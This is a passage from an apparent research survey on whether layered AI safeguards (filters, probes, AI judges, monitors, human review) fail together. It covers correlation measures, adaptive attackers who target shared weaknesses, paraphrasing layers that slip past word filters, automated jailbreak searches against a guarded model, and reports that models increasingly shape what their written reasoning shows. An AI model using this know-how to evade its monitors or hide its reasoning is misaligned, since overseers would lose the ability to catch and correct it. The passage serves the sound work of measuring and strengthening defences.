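AI monitors share a weak point too, because they typically read the reasoning a model writes down while planning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make such monitoring work are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what the text shows when told to. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of these properties were weakening faster than they had expected.

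In OpenAI's monitoring stack, this could weaken Layers 1 and 2 at the same time, since both rely partly on what the agent writes. The probes in Layer 0 don't read the reasoning, and Layer 3 also has network logs, so these two layers may become more valuable even if their miss rates don't improve.

The damage could extend beyond live monitoring. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. An auditor or investigator who relies on the same written reasoning as the monitor would lose it when the monitor does. A company with a separate team for each stage could then find that all three had become less reliable together.

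Using a developer's own models as monitors may make this worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, mentions AISI's warning that models of the same family may have similar blind spots.

Because the dependency weakens as models improve, a φ measured on one generation of models may be too low for the next. A tester would have to run the layers together again with each new model, even if the layers hadn't changed.

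### What a correlated layer is still worth

Defenders of layering reply that correlation shrinks the gain from a second layer without removing it. For two layers with the same miss rate p, the second one stops this share of the attacks that get past the first:

(1 − p) × (1 − φ)

In the example of easy and hard attacks, the second classifier catches 0.8 × 0.8, or about 64%, of the attacks that the first one misses. Under independence it would catch 80%. It still cuts successful attacks from 20% to 7.24%, a reduction many companies would pay for. If the miss rates are equal, the gain disappears only when φ is 1, meaning the layers miss exactly the same attacks.

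The software experiments support this reply. Knight and Leveson reported that in the study with students, the failure rate fell from 0.0007 for an average version to 0.00004 for an average group of three, about seventeen times lower. The gain in Ron and colleagues' study was smaller: average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Nearly a third of the groups of three still failed on some inputs. Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment with professional programmers, in which a backup version prevented about 70% of the main version's failures.

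Those are averages, and some of the students' groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions. This can happen because two bad versions can outvote a good one. Under the veto rule, an extra layer can't let more attacks through unless it changes what the other layers do, but it can still be a poor use of money. Of the university experiments that Knight and Leveson reviewed, only one compared several versions with other ways of improving a program, such as more thorough testing.

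So the reply helps a company decide whether to add a filter, but it doesn't support a claim of a very low joint miss rate. A company can't look up φ to correct such a claim, because calculating φ requires counting joint misses. Researchers have begun to count them for AI layers.

Counting failures takes many attacks when the target failure rate is low. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, a tester who wants 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 times needs to see it succeed about 4,600 times without failing. For a limit of once in 10,000, the number is about 46,000.

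## The view that only the whole stack can be measured

The formula with φ assumes that every layer examines the same unaltered attack and that the attacker behaves as he did in the test. In a real stack, the layers usually run one after another, and one layer may alter the text that the next one reads. The attacker may also change his message after seeing what gets blocked. Some researchers therefore consider the stack a different system from its parts and trust only figures that come from attacking the assembled stack.

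### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three quantities that people tend to mix up when they talk about layers failing together. With simpler names than theirs, they are:

| Quantity | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| **Request overlap** | Attacks each layer alone, with messages written to beat that layer, and checks whether the same harmful requests succeed each time |
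| **Joint miss rate** | Sends identical messages to every layer and counts the ones they all miss |
| **Residual** | Attacks the assembled stack and counts the requests that succeed |

The formula with φ describes the joint miss rate. Knight and Leveson measured this rate by giving all 27 of their programs the same inputs. But the most obvious experiment on AI filters, attacking each in turn and comparing the results, measures request overlap, because a determined attacker writes a different message for each filter. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work described defences that "fail on the same inputs" when the inputs were different. They have since measured all three quantities on one seven-layer stack.

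Request overlap and the residual can be far apart. Suppose one filter admits only messages under 50 words, another admits only messages over 60, and someone wants to get 100 requests for soup recipes past both. They can get every request past the first filter by keeping it short, and past the second by padding it. Request overlap is total, and multiplying the two success rates predicts that all 100 requests will get through. None do, because no message is both under 50 words and over 60.

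Nobody would use that stack, since it also blocks every harmless message, but real layers can conflict in a milder way. A likelihood filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable, such as strings of random characters. An attacker can evade it by writing fluent sentences, but as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, fluency doesn't help him evade a classifier that judges meaning. If his best trick against the classifier is a string of odd characters, the likelihood filter may catch it. He then needs one message that gets past both layers, which may be much harder to find than a separate message for each.

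The error can also go the other way. Suppose a company wants to stop its chatbot from discussing umbrellas. The first layer paraphrases every message to disrupt tricks that depend on exact wording, and the second blocks any message containing the word "umbrella". If 100 messages all use the word, the second layer alone blocks all of them, so the joint miss rate is zero. In the stack, the first layer changes "umbrella" to "something to keep the rain off", which the second layer doesn't block and the chatbot still understands. All 100 messages get through, although both layers are working as designed.

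### Accidents in which the parts work

Researchers studying industrial accidents reached a similar view decades earlier. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) argued that some systems will inevitably have accidents because of two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, meaning a disturbance in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

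One of his examples is a tanker that grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, then along a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Firefighters later opened a door, set off more explosions and retreated. Three nearly empty gas cylinders stored behind the door had burst in the heat, but the firefighters believed that the oil was producing explosive gas. An inspector could have passed the pump room, the engine room and the storage space separately without foreseeing any of this.

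Perrow was especially doubtful about backup parts. Drawing on an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, he wrote that engineers' main defence against failures with a common cause was to add redundant components, and that these were also the main source of such failures. For example, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core.

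The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this reasoning to security after the attacks of September 2001, when officials were hurrying to put more guards at nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) describes three ways extra protection can backfire.

An extra part can bring its own way of defeating all the others. Sagan's example is an aircraft engine, which keeps the plane flying if the others stop but can also explode and destroy it. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, imagines a very bad engine that fails on one flight in ten, with one failure in ten being an explosion that destroys the plane. Any one working engine is enough to fly on, and the engines fail independently. His figures give these chances of losing the plane on a flight:

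| Engines | At least one explodes | All fail without exploding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.07% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.007% | 3.9% |

Adding a second engine makes the plane much safer, but adding a third makes it slightly less safe. With the beta factor, a shared cause sets a minimum risk that extra layers can't lower, but here each extra engine raises that minimum. Boeing used this kind of calculation, with far more reliable engines, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines than with more.

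People who know that others are also checking may check less carefully, which Sagan called social shirking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people reviewed before it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards stop 84% of attacks, five stop 56% and six stop none.

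Sagan's last mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. He blamed overcompensation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers at the booster rockets' manufacturer first wanted to delay the launch because cold weather might stop a rubber seal from working. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal, but the cold had weakened both.

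The strength of these effects matters a great deal, and Sagan had to assume it. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the data weren't public and that other assumptions were at least as plausible. If each extra guard cuts everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value instead of 15 percentage points, five guards stop about 92% of attacks. If the cut is 5%, a large enough force stops nearly all of them. Extra guards might also make each other more effective. Bunn cited guards who said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight in a bigger force.

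Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's mechanisms and found that adding guards could make security worse through common-mode failures, which here means insiders helping the attackers. Shirking aggravated the problem, but overcompensation alone didn't cause it. Because the simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it shows that they can produce the effect, but not how often they do.

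Sagan and Bunn agree that guards affect each other. Testing a sixth guard alone therefore wouldn't show what he adds. The same is true of human reviewers in an AI stack, since a reviewer who knows that three classifiers have already passed a case may give it less attention than he gave the cases in his own test.

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with 27 programs, went further than Perrow in one respect: she argued that accidents can happen without any component failing. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft lowered its legs during descent, this produced a brief false signal, as the engineers expected. The software interpreted the signal as a landing, as specified, and shut down the engines. The lander crashed although its legs, software and engines had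 all met their requirements. Leveson and her colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the system, not of its components. The paraphraser and the word filter are a small example of the same problem.

They also think Perrow was too pessimistic. He put commercial aircraft and nuclear weapons in his most dangerous category, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. Air traffic control is safe because engineers divided the sky into sectors that hardly interact and kept plenty of space between planes. These critics would rather remove a hazard or simplify the design than add backups, which they rank among the least effective and most expensive safety measures.

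This helps people who measure layers separately, because separate tests become more informative if engineers can design layers that barely affect each other. Chemical engineers try to do this with separate sensors and valves. An output classifier that reads only the chatbot's reply comes fairly close, but a layer that rewrites messages for all the others does not, because it changes what they receive.

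### An attacker who chooses the cases

Even when layers never affect each other, measuring what each contributes is difficult if someone is trying to beat them. A tester calculates φ on a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive attacker can use others.

In the earlier example of easy and hard attacks, 7.24% got past both classifiers. An attacker who notices which kind works better will send only hard ones. The share that gets past both then about doubles, to 14.44%, although the classifiers haven't changed. But φ falls from about 0.20 to zero, because the attacks no longer differ in difficulty. The 14.44% is the product of the two miss rates on hard attacks, 38% × 38%. A tester who measured φ on the new attacks could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the safeguards.

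The rate of rare simultaneous failures changes most when an attacker chooses the inputs. If Knight and Leveson's programs had been filters, an attacker who found the two inputs in a million on which eight of them failed at once could have used those inputs every time.

Layers with opposite weaknesses hold up better. When the second classifier was strong where the first was weak and vice versa, 0.76% of easy attacks and the same share of hard ones got past both, so an attacker gains nothing by switching between them. The attacker can still look for a third kind of attack that the tester didn't consider. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite research on combined classifiers in which an attacker who targets a property they all share defeats the whole group with the effort needed to defeat one.

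An attacker who must beat every layer with one message may also do worse than the test suggested, as with the word counts. A φ from a fixed set can therefore be too high or too low.

### When many weak layers don't help

*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from the adversarial argument that one very secure layer is better than many weak ones against highly skilled attackers. An intelligent attacker can probe every layer and aim at the weakest point of each, and above a certain level of skill may get past any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. For example, no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs will keep out government hackers who know of flaws that nobody else does.

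Another objection in the post is that more layers make it harder to think clearly about the whole defence, and the points where they interact give an attacker more to exploit. For a superhuman AI, OscarD would much prefer one strong argument for its safety, simple enough to check step by step, to many vague ones. OscarD admits that such arguments are hard to find and can contain unnoticed mistakes, which is also the usual reason for wanting a backup.

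The post concedes that weak layers can still be very useful if their failures are uncorrelated, or at least less correlated. Each layer only has to have a small chance of stopping an attack or make it modestly harder. Ten independent layers that each stop only 20% of attacks, for example, together let through about 11%. But if one attacker in twenty is skilled enough to beat any layer of that kind, at least 5% of attacks will succeed however many layers the company adds. Those attackers are probably the ones it most needs to stop. Skill acts as a common cause of failure, so the value of weak layers depends on who is attacking.

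### What whole-stack tests cost

If only the whole stack is worth measuring, somebody has to attack it, and realistic attacks are expensive. American nuclear plants test their guards with mock raids in which both sides carry laser weapons. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*, each plant was tested about once every eight years before the 2001 attacks and about once every three years since. Bunn considers the raids enormously valuable for finding weaknesses, but the defenders know when a test is happening, so it may not reveal the shirking that worried Sagan.

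Testing the whole stack can't measure very rare failures, as was also true for Beedle's vessel. American aviation regulators want every safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Downer points out that multiplying the failure rates of two backup parts was supposed to avoid the limit on testing hours, but testing the parts together runs into that limit again.

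A whole-stack result also gives testers little help in deciding what to fix. Suppose the residual rises from 4% to 9% in a month when a company has updated the chatbot, retrained the input filter and changed the reviewers' instructions. To find the cause, testers have to undo the changes one at a time and attack again each time. Each round needs new attacks, because attacks that worked on one arrangement may not be the best against the next.

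No one can test every arrangement either. Five layers can run in 120 different orders even with all of them switched on, and a company such as OpenAI uses different layers for different workloads. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a layer's strength depends on the stack, the attacker and the model it protects. That limits whole-stack figures too, since a residual measured at 2% against one team of testers may be much higher against a better team or after the next model update.

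Bunn recommended that planners assessing guards keep their computer models, which calculate the outcome of a battle from the size of each side, and correct them with results from the mock raids. An AI company could similarly use cheap tests of single layers to choose and repair those layers, and a smaller number of attacks on the full stack to find out how far off the prediction from those tests is.

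## Do different layers miss the same cases?

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) counted joint misses for written rules and AI judges, two kinds of safeguard that companies already combine. Both check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database or uploading a password, before they run. A judge and the rules jointly missed about as many dangerous actions as the product rule predicts, whereas two judges jointly missed nearly five times as many.

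### Rules and judges on the same actions

The rules belong to AgentTrust, a safety system that Yang also developed. It compares the text of each action with 174 patterns and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or send to human review. Four language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, read the same text and chose from the same verdicts.

The test used 1,119 actions whose correct verdicts were known. The correct verdict was to block 560 of them, allow 379, and only warn about the rest. Nobody rewrote an action to get past the layers, so the results may not hold against an adaptive attacker.

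| Pair | Each misses alone | Product rule predicts | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules and Opus** | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| **Haiku and Opus** | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Opus missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions. The rules caught 52 of those, or 88%, almost the same share as they catch overall. Haiku catches 89% of dangerous actions overall, but it caught only 30 of the 59 that Opus missed, or 51%. Tested alone, Haiku looks slightly better than the rules, but it is much worse at catching what Opus misses.

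The other pairs followed the same pattern. The median φ between the rules and a judge was 0.00, and none of the four correlations was statistically significant. The median between two judges was 0.34, and all six correlations were significant.

### The effective number of layers

Yang turns a joint miss rate into a number of layers by asking how many independent, equally good layers would let through the same share of attacks. If g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product), the effective number of layers is

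n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For Haiku and Opus, g is 10.5% and the joint miss rate is 5.2%, so n is 2.96 / 2.25, or about 1.3. For the rules and Opus, g is 11.9% and n is about 2.1. A value slightly above 2 means the pair missed slightly fewer actions together than independence predicts.

If two layers are equally good and always miss the same cases, n is 1. If one is worse than the other, n is higher than 1 even when the worse layer adds nothing. This minimum is the floor:

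floor = ln(miss rate of the best layer) / ln(g)

The floor matters a lot for weak layers. Yang also tried a crude blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions. Pairing it with a judge that misses 10.5% gives a floor of about 1.87, so the pair would look almost like two full layers even if the blocklist never caught anything the judge missed.

These are the main results, counting an action sent to human review as missed:

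| Stack | Effective number of layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Rules and four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 |

The last figure is imprecise because all five layers missed together only twice. Still, one judge with the rules scored higher than four judges without them. Using judges from different vendors didn't help much either. When a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was paired with each of the others, each pair was equivalent to between 1.26 and 1.34 layers.

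The effective number measures overlap and is a poor guide to safety. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks have an effective number of 2 and let through 25%. Two layers that both miss the same 1% of attacks have an effective number of 1 but let through only 1%.

### Why accuracy in a solo test misled

A company choosing a fourth layer for a stack of three judges would probably compare the candidates' miss rates, and Yang tested whether that works. Yang made four stacks of three by leaving out one of four judges at a time. For each stack, Yang counted the dangerous actions that got past it but that a new layer would have caught, then added up the four counts. One action can count more than once, so the totals are useful only for comparing layers.

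| New layer | Misses alone | Extra catches, four stacks added up |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth judge | 13.3% | 22 |
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with extra cloud patterns | 11.1% | 86 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the fourth judge have nearly the same miss rate, but the rules caught about four times as many of the actions that the stacks let through as the fourth judge did. Adding the extra patterns, which were written for cloud computing, cut the rules' miss rate by 20%. The stacks still let through exactly the same actions, because all four judges were already catching every cloud action that the patterns newly caught. The patterns therefore improved the rules' solo contribution without changing their last-in contribution.

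The effective number of layers was misleading here too. On the cloud actions, it fell from 1.96 to 1.71 for the rules paired with GPT-5.5. The rules had become more accurate, which lowered g, but the pair still jointly missed the same seven actions. Someone choosing layers by this number alone would have rated the improved rules lower, even though the stack was just as safe.

This result shows that a company can improve one layer and get no extra protection from the stack. It covers only one set of patterns and fewer than 20 newly caught actions, so it doesn't show that extra rules usually add nothing. These rules would also have been useful in a product that runs them without judges.

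### Counting cases sent to human review

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to human review, compared with between 2 and 17 for the other judges and 3 for the rules. Whether those 47 count as stopped makes a large difference, and Yang found five conclusions that changed with the answer:

| Comparison | Review counts as stopped | Review counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
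| φ between GPT-5.5 and another judge | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Significant wins for rules plus a judge over two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Extra catches when GPT-5.5 joins the other three judges | 21 | 13 |
| Effective number for pairs with GPT-5.5 | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Each time, counting review as a success made GPT-5.5 look like by far the most accurate judge and the least correlated with the others. When review counted as a miss, GPT-5.5 was an ordinary judge, and its advantage in effective number over pairs of Claude models halved.

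Neither count is right for every company. If nobody reads the forwarded cases, or the agent acts before anybody does, review stops nothing. If good reviewers hold each forwarded action until they have checked it, they stop most of the 47. Yang had no data on reviewers, but a company that has such data can calculate its own miss rate. GPT-5.5 let 8 dangerous actions through without review. If reviewers stop 80% of the 47 it forwards, about 9 more get through, and the miss rate is roughly 3%. A company should therefore report how many cases each layer forwards and measure its reviewers separately, because otherwise a judge that forwards everything could be reported as having a miss rate of zero.

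### Model versions

Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches of questions. For 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a log field naming the answering model. The switch affected 79% of the dangerous cloud actions but only 32% of the cases in AgentTrust's own benchmark, so its effect could easily have looked like a difference between the two sets of cases.

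Yang then repeated the test with fixed versions of the three Claude models. Counting actions sent for review as stopped, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions, where Sonnet 5 had missed 95. It also raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. Yet the overlap between layers hardly changed, even though the models also received the questions in a different way. Two judges still counted as 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules with a judge as 1.88 to 2.18. Miss rates may need to be measured again with every model update, but the advantage of combining rules with a judge seems more stable.

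### Unfamiliar actions and the failed test of independence

The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two of the three sets of cases and 52.9% (46 of 87) in the third, which covered cloud accounts, networks and similar systems. The low figures make the rules look better than they are, because their developers had tuned them on one of the two easier sets and added new rules when cases in the other exposed a gap. On the cloud set, combining the rules with a judge that misses 10% of dangerous actions would still leave a joint miss rate of about 5%, even if the two missed cases independently. The 87 cloud cases were too few to show whether the rules shared fewer misses with the judges than the judges shared with each other.

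Yang also ran the rules and the three Claude models on 558 risky command-line scripts collected by another team. The rules missed 77% of them, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. On a scale from 0 at the floor to 1 at independence, pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19, and the rules with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, down from at least 0.86 on the original cases. Pairing a judge with the rules was still better than pairing it with another judge, but multiplying the miss rates would have been a mistake for either kind of pair.

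A median φ of zero also doesn't establish independence, because a small sample can hide a correlation. Yang set a standard in advance, which required the data to show that the odds ratio was between one half and two. This ratio is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed, divided by the odds that it misses one the rules caught. None of the four pairs met the standard. The rules and GPT-5.5 missed only two actions together when sending an action to review counted as stopping it, and the plausible range for their odds ratio ran from 0.31 to 10.

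Yang also considered a looser standard, a φ reliably below 0.30. All four pairs met it, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, two judges that clearly fail together, so Yang rejected it. We can conclude only that the test detected no correlation between the rules and the judges on these cases.

### Why judges from different companies agree on mistakes

Earlier studies had already found that language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. The 60% can't be converted into φ because it leaves out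 how often both models are wrong. The measure also isn't informative for safeguards that can only block or allow, because any two that miss the same case have given the same wrong answer.

Accurate models often agree by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that subtracts this chance agreement. Even with that correction, mistakes across 130 models became more alike as the models became more capable.

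The same study also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated a small model from its own family as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model as right 67% of the time. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model scored 41%. The link between similarity and higher marks remained after controlling for accuracy. This fits the AI Security Institute's warning that models of the same family may have similar blind spots.

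Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Each was right between 91% and 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Smaller models with downloadable weights were right about 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models.

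Adding a weaker model can therefore stop more attacks than adding a second strong one. Suppose these rates held for blocking attacks, so that a leading model misses 8% and a small one 34%. By the formula for φ, two leading models would both miss about 4.8% of attacks, while a leading model and a small one would both miss about 3.6%. The small model would probably raise many more false alarms, so the company would have to decide whether the additional blocked attacks justify them.

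The small models did less well under a majority vote. Hossain and colleagues found that the three leading models were right 93.3% of the time, while a panel of eleven that included the small models was right 91.5% of the time. Weak judges can outvote strong ones in a majority vote, which can't happen under the veto rule.

The same distinction matters for Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a test of nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average φ between their errors was 0.39. Kohli used a formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated judges are worth:

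k / (1 + (k − 1) × average φ)

The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, about the same as the best single judge. But all nine were wrong together on only 5.1% of the questions, compared with 28% for the best judge alone. A panel whose majority vote adds almost nothing could therefore still be useful if any one judge can veto, provided that the company can tolerate the false alarms. Kohli's number of votes and Yang's number of layers measure different things, so a company shouldn't compare them.

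Human reviewers may share fewer errors with each other than AI reviewers do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made when forecasting the answers to 568 questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 with each other, while human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Errors in numerical forecasts are only loosely comparable with a safeguard's misses. These correlations also don't show how much a person's errors overlap with a model's, which a company adding human review to AI judges would need to know.

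It would help to predict which models will miss the same cases before testing them together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict this by compressing texts from 38 models. If two models write in similar patterns, a file containing text from both compresses especially well. After correcting for which characters each model uses, they compared the results with the models' wrong answers on ten other tests. Pairs with the most different patterns shared about half as much excess failure as the most similar pairs. The relationship had the same direction on all ten tests but was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after they controlled for ability and similarity of meaning. A company could use this method to shortlist models but would still have to test them together.

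### How much of the overlap comes from difficulty

Shared difficulty is enough to make layers fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee showed, so researchers have tried to work out how much of the overlap it explains. Their estimates differ greatly:

| Study | What made a case count as difficult | Share of the overlap explained |
|---|---|---|
| Yang | Other layers in the stack missed it | 32% to 62% |
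| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Other layers in the stack missed it | 71% |
| Kohli | People disagreed about the answer | 7% to 34% of the lost accuracy |
| Hossain and colleagues | Small models got it wrong | None on one set of questions, about a tenth on another |

These studies covered different tasks, but they probably also disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. A case can be hard for leading language models but easy for people or small models. The overlap in errors on such a case looks unexplained if difficulty means human disagreement, but counts as difficulty if it means that other leading models fail.

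Yang's own figures support this explanation. Difficulty explained 54% of the extra joint misses when only the other two judges' results were used to measure it, counting cases sent to review as stopped. The share fell to 32% when the rules' results were used too, because the rules' misses are a poor guide to which cases judges find hard. Yang concluded that the data couldn't determine the share.

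Judges might also miss the same cases because one trick fools them all, such as encoding a dangerous command so that it looks harmless. Yang checked this and found that, among equally difficult cases, two judges were less likely to both miss a command if it was disguised. But the strictest version of the check relied on at most three joint misses, so it can't rule out disguise as a cause.

A company can measure the joint miss rate of its existing layers without knowing why they miss the same cases, but the reason matters more when the company chooses a replacement. If some cases are hard for leading language models in general, a judge from another vendor will probably miss them too, and a layer that works differently is the better choice.

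### Three or more layers

For two layers, φ and the two miss rates determine the joint miss rate exactly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that this stops being true with three. Consider two stacks of three layers, A, B and C, each facing four equally common attacks:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed in stack X by** | A, B and C | A only | B only | C only |
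| **Missed in stack Y by** | A and B | A and C | B and C | Nobody |

In both stacks, each layer misses half of the attacks, and a quarter of the attacks get past both layers in any pair, exactly as expected if the two layers' misses were independent. Every φ is therefore zero. But 25% of the attacks get past all three layers in stack X and none do in stack Y, while the product rule predicts 12.5% for both, so no calculation that uses only pairs of layers can distinguish the two stacks.

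Chen found in real data that pairwise correlations greatly underestimated how often all the models failed together. All 67 language models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), but a standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted 2.3%. The prediction was accurate for two language models and got worse as more were added, probably because a few problems defeat every model. Seventeen problems is a small number, but the same thing happened on a set of programming tasks. A company with five layers should therefore count the cases that all five miss rather than estimate the number from pairs of layers.

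Multiple-choice tests can hide questions that every model would otherwise miss, because with four options and dozens of models, at least one model will often guess correctly. In multiple-choice form, each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. When Chen removed the answer options, every model missed the same 10 of the 79 questions with complete results.

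A safeguard can also be right by chance, because it chooses between only a few verdicts. A layer that blocked half of all requests at random would halve the joint miss rate of any stack, and its φ with every other layer would be about zero. It would look like an excellent addition by both measures, and only a test on harmless requests would show that it blocks half of those too.

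## Does a stack perform as its parts predict?

Yang's layers all checked the same fixed list of actions, and nobody was trying to get past them. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a harder test. They attacked seven safeguards one at a time, used the results to predict how often an attack would get past all seven, and then attacked the assembled stack. Wherever the test could detect a difference, the stack let through more attacks than predicted. It also refused far more harmless requests.

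### Seven layers around a small model

The layers protected Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training:

- The likelihood filter blocks improbable text.
- A token-anomaly filter blocks text with unusual tokens, the fragments in which a model reads text.
- An early probe and a middle probe read the model's internal activity at two depths.
- A guard model, Meta's Llama Guard 3, checks both the request and the answer.
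- A refusal prompt is extra text that makes the model readier to refuse.
- A copy-and-vote layer makes several altered copies of a message, has the model answer each, and returns an answer from the majority.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and two automated searches for wording that gets a harmful answer. The long search tested about 720 messages per request, and the short search, which works differently, tested about 24. They ran each search three times against every layer, making 300 attempts per layer. They also sent each layer 100 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

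| Protection | Long search succeeds | Short search succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| **Token-anomaly filter** | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| **Likelihood filter** | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| **Early probe** | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| **Middle probe** | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| **Refusal prompt** | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| **Copy-and-vote** | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| **Guard model** | 3% | 19% | 26% |

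The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the long search. Copy-and-vote helped a little, and the other five layers made no measurable difference, though they weren't broken. The likelihood filter, for example, blocked every message from an older style of attack that adds a string of odd characters, but none of the fluent messages that the long search found.

Each row of the table measures two layers, because the model's trained refusals are always active. If the model refuses a request however the attacker words it, the request counts as stopped for every layer in the table, even those that did nothing.

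### How well an attack agrees with itself

The shared model makes φ hard to interpret. If the same requests succeed against two layers, the layers may share a weakness, or the model may simply tend to answer those requests. As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the long search three times on the model with no safeguards and calculated φ between the runs. The three values were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. Two layers would need a φ above this level to show that their failures have more in common than two runs of the same attack.

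No pair had a φ clearly above the controls. The fifteen pairs without the guard model had a φ between 0.488 and 0.646. Five were above 0.620, but the largest excess, for the two probes, was only 0.026. That is too small to be meaningful, since the three control values themselves are spread over 0.094. The six pairs with the guard model had a φ of 0.110 or less, because the guard model let too little through to leave much to correlate.

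The layers still aren't independent, since a φ near 0.6 is far from zero, but the experiment gives no basis for attributing the overlap to any particular pair of layers. Most of the overlap came from differences in how difficult the requests were. Among requests that succeeded equally often against the undefended model, the average φ for the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the association. A different method, which fits a statistical model to all the attempts, gave a share of 83%.

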